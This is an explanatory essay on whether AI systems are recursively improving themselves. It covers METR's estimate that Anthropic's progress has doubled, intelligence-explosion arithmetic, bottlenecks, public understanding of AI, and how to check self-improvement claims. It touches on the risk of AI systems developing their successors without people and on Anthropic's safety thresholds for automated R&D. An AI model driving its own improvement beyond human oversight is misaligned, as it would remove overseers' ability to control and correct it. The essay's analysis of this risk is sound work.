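A model can use skills it gains in the training loop to help with the research loop. Programming suits reinforcement learning because a test program can check the result, and much of AI research is programming. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 programming tasks with tests, and its success rate on new tasks rises from 40% to 80%. Engineers can then use the model to write faster training software, find faults in failed runs and build more tasks with tests, all of which help to train the next model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive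 Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that this kind of training explains the recent gains in programming, but adds that a model can get better at tasks with checkable answers without gaining the other abilities it would need to improve itself.

The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI ability. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. These models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. People invented that method, so progress can speed up without AI systems causing it.

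The difference between the loops also matters for plans to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their base models predict text. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the proposal but noted that how well a base model predicts text does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A model could therefore become much better at programming and at helping with AI research through reinforcement learning without getting closer to the limit.

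### Rival definitions

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", used it in 2008 to describe an AI that redesigns its own ways of thinking. In July 2026, the METR researchers noted that the term has looser and stricter meanings, and the table shows who uses each.

| Meaning | Who uses it this way | Has it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Models' abilities help to improve models | Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk | Yes |
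| The feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | Nathan Lambert | Nobody has shown it |
| AI systems develop their successors without people | Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's essay | No |

The last column is a judgment based on the evidence below. People who agree on all of that evidence can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

The METR researchers ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it could produce "self-sustaining acceleration". They worked with several economists to build simple models that split the feedback into its effects. They are least certain about how much a more capable AI system speeds up the discovery of better training methods.

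### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, put forward the best-known version of the argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

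Current versions do not start from a machine that surpasses people at everything. They need four claims:

1. AI systems can do work that improves AI systems.
2. Better AI systems do this work better.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
4. Nothing else that progress requires, such as chips or human judgment, holds it back.

Good's machine can, by definition, design better machines. That doesn't guarantee that the gains will stay large or that everything else needed for progress will improve as quickly, so his claim that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow was too strong.

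The total gain depends heavily on how much each round adds compared with the one before. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a system's score. The table shows the total gain if each later round adds half as much as the previous round, the same amount, or 20% more.

| Rounds completed | Gains halve | Gains stay equal | Gains grow by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
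| 2 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 100 | 259.6 |

If the gains halve each round, the total never exceeds 20, however many rounds follow. The system improves itself in every round of every column, so self-improvement alone doesn't imply an explosion.

The length of each round matters too. If each round brings the same gain but the rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, any number of them would fit into 24 months. In practice the rounds would stop getting shorter at some point, because even a very good researcher has to wait for a training run to finish.

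### What AI systems already do at Anthropic

AI systems can do some of the work of improving AI. Much of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay, which also gives reasons not to take its figures at face value.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, with Claude writing most of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output under each of the standard economic models he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

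The size of the 52-fold speed-up in a small model's training code depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. The test is more useful for comparing one Claude model with another.

In the study of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the Claude-based agents did far better than two human researchers, but they worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a 40-hour week would put in 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. The difference hardly matters to a company that wants results and can afford the computing, but it means the study doesn't compare skill at equal effort.

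It is hard to measure how much faster people work with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate such gains.

METR (2026) reported in February that its controlled experiment, which would normally settle the matter, no longer gave a reliable answer. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the experiment will understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. And it couldn't reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once.

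Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. That length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's programming and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The tasks resemble much of the daily work of AI research, but someone else chooses the goal for the model.

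### Choosing what to try

A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and when to give up on an idea. Salvaggio describes a July 2026 study that tested this by giving AI agents open research questions. The questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the human researchers then graded their work.

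The agents could do the engineering but did badly at the rest of the research. They persisted with approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback. The study concluded that an agent can't choose good hypotheses, or decide to start again, by making small improvements to a score. People who have just spent months on a question may grade someone else's approach to it harshly. Still, unpublished questions make this a more realistic test of research than a benchmark with a fixed scoring program.

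Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between that suggestion and what the researcher did. It chose the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

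Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favoured the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were mistakes, a model with these success rates would do better than the researcher about 31% of the time, which would make it useful as an adviser but not good enough to replace the researcher.

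These results support the claim that better models do better research, at least on the tasks tested. They provide less evidence about whether better models are better at improving models. The AIDE² experiment described earlier tested that more directly, but its result was inconclusive.

### METR's estimate of the pace

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic to find out. They saw data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

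The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that the speed of progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

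AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier real-world work.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2. This guess is much harder to check than the benchmark trend. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore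 have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR itself is quite unsure.

The finding still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already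 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

A doubled pace does not show that the gains will keep growing. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, next year's gain could be 40, another 20, or less. METR would need to repeat the measurement to see whether the pace rises again.

### What it takes to double the pace

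Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must triple to 3 units to bring the total to 4.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so doubling their work alone doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra assumes for simplicity that researchers' work and experimental computing matter equally. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much work. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, she estimates a range of about four to nine times as much work. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because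 several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier ideas.

Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and her estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that the estimate of AI's share leaves out something important. A company whose researchers can test ideas faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

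(researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

To double progress, researchers would have to do about 3.5 times as much work with the same amount of computing, but only twice as much if the computing also doubled. Tadepalli calculates that in the second case, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain what it found, but this doesn't directly answer Tadepalli, who is concerned with the computing that researchers use to try out ideas.

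Part of this dispute is about how to divide the credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably count the chips as an effect of AI. As Tadepalli also concludes, the distinction is important for a government that wants to slow AI development, because it can restrict chips more easily than ideas.

### When ideas get harder to find

Easier improvements tend to be found first, so later ones take more work. Suppose each improvement in training takes 20% more work to find than the last, but also makes the AI systems that look for the next one more productive. If their productivity rises by 30% each time, the pace of improvements will more than double after ten rounds. If their productivity rises by only 10% each time, the pace will fall by more than half over the same ten rounds, even though the AI systems keep improving.

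Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over which of these two percentages is larger, and nobody has published good measurements of either. METR's July note lists data that companies could release to help, as well as reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data, computing or experiments. The METR researchers don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

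Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that AI systems' productivity will keep rising faster than ideas get harder to find, and a single year of faster progress can't establish that.

### Chips, experiments and human review

Even if AI systems keep finding good ideas, the work they don't speed up may limit how fast a company can use them. If AI makes 90% of a project ten times as fast and leaves the other 10% as it was, the project takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the 90% took no time, the project would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit with human code review. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. This helps, but Anthropic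 estimates it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Computing power is the other obvious limit. Kaplan considers it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. But a company can make a lot of progress without ever-larger training runs. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of models' abilities in recent years, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than outsiders had generally assumed.

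Improvements vary in how much computing they take to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing that went into 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of the time. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing needed doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concluded that a cap on computing would probably not slow innovation dramatically by itself.

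Some ideas also show their full benefit only at a large scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced the older LSTM design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the Transformer used computing about 6 times more efficiently than the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 28 times more efficiently at 10^17. By extrapolation, the advantage was about 91 times at the scale of the models that introduced the Transformer in 2017. An AI system that could run only small experiments would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage.

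This weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone. Past progress in algorithms happened while computing power was growing fast, so some of that progress was due to the added computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. He thinks companies measure their algorithms' progress every few months, and that computing power grows too little in that time to inflate the measurements much. This is a guess about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the data that would test it.

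METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further over the next year. This finding matters because METR's staff saw far more than outsiders can. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the reasoning.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems are improving AI systems, and he expects momentous changes. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published earlier in 2026 in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an explosion, because friction reduces the gain from each round of improvement.

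Some of the friction comes from how narrow automated research is. An agent can work on improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers balance many goals at once. A change that raises a model's mathematics score may make its writing worse. In Lambert's experience, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

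He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar ideas. If 40 agents each had an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one would solve it 98.5% of the time. If all 40 always gave the same answer, the chance would still be 10%. Lambert adds that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips.

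Anthropic responds to some of this in its essay. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from a brilliant new idea. In its view, Claude already does this routine work well, so even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could spend nearly all their time on that and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic also suspects that models may learn this judgment, as they learned to explain jokes. Anthropic has an interest in people believing this, but its description of how AI research usually proceeds is reasonable, and Lambert also expects agents to take over a good deal of routine model research.

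METR's later estimate is consistent with Lambert's view, because the pace could double once when a company first uses good agents throughout its work. Two or three further doublings would be hard to reconcile with his view.

Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the scale used. If task length doubles every few months, it grows exponentially in hours, but its logarithm, which Epoch AI uses, grows in a straight line. On that logarithmic scale, progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. According to Anthropic, the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, and METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. This is some evidence of acceleration, though part of the speedup may come from the invention of reasoning models.

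### Feedback from a loudspeaker

Salvaggio compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, with each echo feeding the next until only noise is left. He points out that current agents are many copies of one model, and that a loop needs variety to improve anything. He sees the July study as an example because the agents repeated themselves when they should have looked for new information or different ideas.

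The photocopier comparison fits a model that only rereads and rewrites its own text, but it fits research less well because experiments bring in information from outside the model. When an agent changes the training code for a small model and runs it, the score may show that the agent's idea was wrong, however many copies of the agent predicted it would work. In this way the research loop is more like AlphaZero than a photocopier, although a game of Go takes far less computation than a training run.

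Lack of variety is a more serious problem. Developers can run agents based on different models, or give them different starting material, but this helps only as far as the agents think differently. Even when an experiment shows that an idea has failed, the agent still has to recognise the failure and think of something else to try, and in the July study agents were bad at both.

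## How far understanding without technical training can reach

Following a dispute about the pace of AI research takes less knowledge than judging who is right. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans set out a scale for such differences in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Reagle (2009) summarises the scale in *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*. The table gives the scale's five levels of specialist knowledge simpler names and adds examples from AI training.

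| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowing a slogan | "AI now trains itself" |
| Popular understanding | Training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely, so a model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail |
| Reading the papers | DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |
| Talking with specialists | Asking an engineer whether a run collapsed because two programs calculated slightly different probabilities |
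| Doing the work | Finding the cause and getting the run to work |

Collins and Evans call slogans "beer-mat knowledge". Pub quizzes require this level of knowledge, according to *Spot the physicist*, a review of their book in Physics World. Such knowledge doesn't help with anything new. For example, someone who knows only that AI trains itself can't work out whether correcting a chatbot is part of that training.

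Popular understanding goes deeper, but Reagle notes that it suits only settled science. How a reward changes a model's weights is settled, so a good popular account of it will stay correct. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, and a popular account may present one side's view as fact.

A non-expert who reads the papers may still not know what specialists consider important. Many early papers on reinforcement learning reported large gains for Qwen models. A careful reader could have understood every number in them without knowing that even rewarding answers at random can raise those models' scores.

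### Learning by talking

Collins and Evans argue that people can learn a specialty's language, and much of its judgment, through long conversation with specialists, without doing the work themselves. They call this interactional expertise. Collins tested the idea on himself after decades of studying physicists who look for gravitational waves. As he describes in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (2018), a physicist set technical questions, and Collins and a specialist answered them without looking anything up. Other physicists then tried to tell whose answers were whose, and Collins did better than the specialist. In a later test, he scored nearly as well as a panel of specialists and clearly better than physicists from other fields.

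Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that such a person's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. The tests support a weaker conclusion because, as Physics World's reviewer points out, they excluded mathematical questions. A gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his own work. A similar rule for AI training would exclude the question of whether to divide by the standard deviation in GRPO. Collins replies to such doubts that managers of large physics projects make sound technical decisions without working on the equipment themselves.

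The reviewer would also rather have a paper checked by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who talks fluently about the subject. That seems right for many questions about AI. A biologist who has run hundreds of experiments might notice an unfair comparison sooner than a journalist who knows everyone at the leading AI companies. A review in American Scientist adds that the scheme works less well when several specialties compete over a problem. For example, the dispute over how much AI speeds up AI research involves engineering, economics and benchmark design.

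### What people think a chatbot does

Most people start well below the level needed to read papers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Mishra (2026) analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?* While 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, far fewer knew how chatbots do it.

| What a chatbot does when someone asks it a question | Share of respondents |
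|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses the next words from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a person writes | 6% |

Regular users did no better, and only 27% chose the right answer. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% of respondents said it had read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote rules for it, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer was scored as wrong but is partly true, because developers did use many human-written answers in post-training. The "right" answers also describe only a base model. None of the questions Mishra reports covers reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

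Picturing a chatbot as a database of stored answers makes self-improvement hard to understand, because practising on problems would not improve a database unless someone added new answers to it. Someone who knows that the model assigns probabilities to possible next words can at least see that a score might change those probabilities.

Familiarity doesn't seem to correct such pictures. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of American adults said in February 2026 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. That measures awareness, not understanding. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compared the two in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Overall, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, and respondents on average judged 48% of 12 statements about AI correctly.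 Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%.

These scores may be better than chance, even though they look no better than a coin toss. In an earlier round of the survey, the Rutgers RAD Collaboratory also let people answer "not sure". If the 2026 round did the same, people who honestly chose that answer would score lower than people who guessed. The respondents also weren't a random sample of the population. The comparison between daily users and everyone else is more informative than the scores, because both groups judged the same statements.

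There is less evidence about the comparisons people use for AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans to rank five animals by how "AI-like" they seemed. Ants got the most first-place votes (25%), though bees ranked higher on average, and half of respondents put llamas last. YouGov interprets this as an intuition that AI is about networks and coordination, but the question was playful and the answers don't show how people reason about AI. Researchers could test whether the comparison to a dog and its treat misleads people by explaining training with it to one group and without it to another, then asking both whether the model wants its reward. Such studies seem to be scarce.

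### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a series of experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later studies found it in experts and children too.

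One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works and wants instructions for connecting it, not an account of radio waves. Daily chatbot users could easily make this mistake, which would explain the high confidence they reported in the Rutgers survey.

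People can also feel that they understand something better because others understand it. In an experiment in *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants rated their own understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they read that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they read that scientists did not. A reader might feel more certain about reinforcement learning because they know that engineers at OpenAI understand it.

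### When an explanation is too easy

Clear writing can add to this overconfidence. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues gave 73 German adults four health questions from an imaginary friend, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each question came with a real article that supported the claim. Two articles came from the popular press and two from publications for experts.

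After reading the popular articles, participants agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their understanding and were less inclined to consult an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that easy articles give "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, 2016).

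These were real articles, so they differed in more than difficulty. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an earlier experiment that kept the medical argument the same and only replaced technical terms with familiar words. The results were similar, so wording alone can produce the effect.

In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students animated video summaries of four psychology studies, in either plain or scientific language. On a scale from 1 to 7, plain language raised the average credibility rating from 4.56 to 5.16, and students' confidence that they could evaluate the study from 3.11 to 3.52. The plain versions did not clearly raise students' readiness to make a decision without further information. A four-and-a-half-minute video warning about the easiness effect made no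 difference.

These figures are less alarming than the effect's name suggests, since students' average confidence was below the middle of the scale even after the plain videos. The studies were also real, so finding them more credible wasn't necessarily a mistake.

None of these experiments were about reinforcement learning or synthetic data, but the results probably carry over to some extent. Salzmann and colleagues note that others have found the easiness effect in medicine, climate policy, technology and education. AI training also uses unusually many everyday words with special meanings, such as "reward" and "learn", which can make a sentence feel clear to readers who haven't understood it. Salzmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect appeared only when a claim fitted what readers already believed. If that holds for AI, the photocopier comparison will mainly convince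 people who already expect AI to fail.

Specialists disagree on whether AI will soon improve itself without people, whereas a doctor can usually answer a question about blood pressure in a way that most other doctors would accept. A reader who defers to one AI specialist might therefore only replace their own overconfidence with the specialist's.

### The case for simple explanations

Simple explanations also improve understanding. *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* compared plain summaries of psychology studies with scientific abstracts in an experiment with 166 people. People understood the plain summaries more accurately, found them more credible, and felt more confident about making a decision. Making the text harder to read in order to prevent overconfidence would also reduce understanding.

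Simple explanations can also be accurate. *Reinforcement Learning for Grade-Schoolers*, by Gwern, describes a brain that plays many games. Every neuron that fired in a winning game gets stronger, and every neuron that fired in a losing game gets weaker, even if it did something good. Gwern adds, "This may sound bad, but on average it works." A child who follows this understands why training can weaken a correct step in a failed attempt, which puzzles many adults. Gwern also lists the 17 chapters of a standard textbook, only one of which is about the family of methods that includes GRPO. So a person can understand the principle of GRPO without most of the textbook, but the children's explanation would not help them repair a training run.

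Specialists don't understand everything either. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil calls lay explanations remarkably coarse and full of gaps, but adds that scientists may not be so different. Since science works anyway, he thinks there is hope for lay understanding too. A non-expert therefore needs to know which questions they understand well enough to answer.

### Questions that concepts settle

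A mechanism and one clear example are enough to show that a model can learn from its own output. STaR improved a model by training it on its own solutions, after using an answer key to remove the wrong ones. Later experiments may change how useful people think the method is, but they can't show that it is impossible.

A reader who understands the concepts can also judge whether one claim follows from another, without data from an AI company. A system that keeps improving itself need not improve explosively, because if each gain is half the last, the total stays below a fixed limit. Similarly, an answer can get a higher reward without being better, because the judge may have made a mistake.

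Explanations that a non-expert can follow rarely show how much or how often something happens. A non-expert can understand why model collapse occurs when each model trains only on the last one's unchecked output. But that doesn't mean collapse will noticeably harm the next version of a particular chatbot, because that depends on what its developers put into the training data.

Some everyday questions involve both concepts and facts. If someone asks whether ChatGPT learns from their conversations, they need to understand the difference between feeding a conversation back into the model and changing its weights. Whether OpenAI may later use the conversation for training depends on the company's policies and the user's settings, which the user can look up.

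### Questions that a careful reader can look up

Readers who have never trained a model can find out who scored a result and on which test if they have some vocabulary and patience, because researchers usually report this. The same is true of how many attempts the model had, how often the researchers repeated the experiment, which models they used, and whether a person chose the final version.

How a score is calculated can change what it means. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME for single answers and 86.7% for the most common of 64 answers. Both scores are correct, and a reader who looks up how DeepSeek counted can choose between them without an expert.

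Someone who knows the difference between software and weights could also correct The Next Web's headline about Claude's "own code" in a few minutes by checking it against Anthropic's essay.

Careful reading works only if the developers have published the information. A reader can learn that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate, and who has seen the redacted evidence, but not what it contained.

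### Questions that need a practitioner

Other questions depend on knowing what could have gone wrong, and papers seldom spell that out. Collins argues that most of what experts know is tacit, meaning they learned it by working with other experts and couldn't fully write it down. He also defines experts by whether they belong to a group of practitioners, not by whether they are right, so a practitioner's opinion may still be wrong.

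**Was the baseline tuned fairly?** A baseline is the older method or untrained model that researchers compare their new method with. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try 20 settings for the new method and keep the best, but try only one for the old, the new method will appear about 3.7 points better on average. A held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chosen settings really are better, but the old method would have gained as much from 20 tries.

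A reader can look up which settings the researchers used, but it takes experience to know which ones they should have tried. In DeepSeek's comparison of GRPO with an older method, most of the older method's disadvantage came from using the usual value for one setting. A non-expert would have had no reason to suspect that value.

**Did test material leak into training?** A reader can compare dates, which sometimes rules out a leak. The 2025 AIME can't have been in training text from 2024. If the dates allow a leak, finding out whether one happened is much harder, because companies rarely publish their training text and a leaked problem may appear there in different words. Specialists look for indirect signs. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the text of many MATH-500 problems when given only the first part. Specialists are needed to devise and run such tests, and to judge whether memory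 is the only plausible explanation for the results.

Small experiments don't reliably show whether a result will hold at scale. DeepSeek's method failed on its first small models before it worked on a far larger one, while other methods help a small model and do little for a large one. A practitioner who has seen many such results can make a better guess, but often only a larger experiment will settle the question.

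Physicists have had similar arguments. In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, about whether work on a 40-metre prototype was enough to justify building detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins, relying on the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, said the project first needed more basic research on noise. Barish replied that the prototype was already sensitive enough and that the rest was engineering. Collins knew enough to take part in the argument, but it was about something nobody had yet built.

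Non-experts should be especially careful when judging how widely a result applies and how much it matters. *Generics in science communication* found that laypeople considered scientific conclusions more widely applicable, more credible and more important than experts did. Most of these laypeople had university degrees, often in scientific subjects, so a general scientific education doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this.

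### A self-test

Someone who wants to know how well they understand reinforcement learning can repeat Rozenblit and Keil's experiment on themselves. Rate your understanding from 1 to 7. Then explain aloud, without looking anything up, what happens in one training step when a model makes eight attempts at "What is 17 × 24?" and two are right. The explanation should answer these questions:

1. Why do the eight attempts differ, although the same model wrote them all?
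2. Where does each attempt's score come from?
3. How does the training program use the other attempts to decide how strongly to push each one up or down?
4. What changes in the model, and what does the model receive?
5. What would happen if all eight attempts were wrong?

You can note the first point where you can't say what happens next, then rate yourself again. People often stop at the third question and say "the model gets rewarded, so it learns", which names the process without explaining it.

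It is important to explain the steps rather than argue for an opinion. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes a summary of experiments in which Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people about political policies. Explaining in detail how a policy would work reduced people's overconfidence and made their views more moderate, but listing reasons for their views did neither. Someone who can give five reasons why AI will or won't improve itself may still be unable to describe a single training step.

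## How to check a claim that an AI system improves itself

In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined what evidence researchers offer when they say a system improves itself. They searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. The search found 173 papers, 153 of them from 2026. In 114 of these, the researchers had built and tested a working improvement loop, and 90 of the 114 papers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

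### Five claims that need different evidence

A higher score at the end of a run suggests that the system got better, but it doesn't show whether the gains came steadily, whether a second run would produce them, or whether the system got better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore separate five claims and count how many of the 90 papers reported the main evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Papers that reported it |
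|---|---|---|
| A better product | The final system beats the original on tasks that played no part in choosing between versions, and the scorer doesn't share the errors of the one used in the loop | 54 of 90 (60%) for the tasks |
| Gains that build up | Tests after several rounds, not only at the end | 27 of the 45 that made the claim |
| Gains that repeat | At least two complete runs from the same start, each with its own test | 20 of 90 (22%) |
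| A better improver | Earlier and later improvers start from the same system with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that made the claim |
| Compounding gains | The comparison of improvers, repeated over time, shows a growing advantage | Not counted |

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, a loop may end with a better system every time researchers run it, even if the score drops in some rounds. A paper that claims only a better product doesn't need to compare improvers.

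The percentages may be too high. An AI assistant did most of the reading, and a person independently read a random sample of 30 papers. The two disagreed on 177 points, and a third reader agreed with the person on 174 of them. Of the 22 papers in the corrected sample that called their systems recursively self-improving, 45% had tested on unused tasks and 14% had tested two or more runs. The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable because a person checked all the comparisons of improvers.

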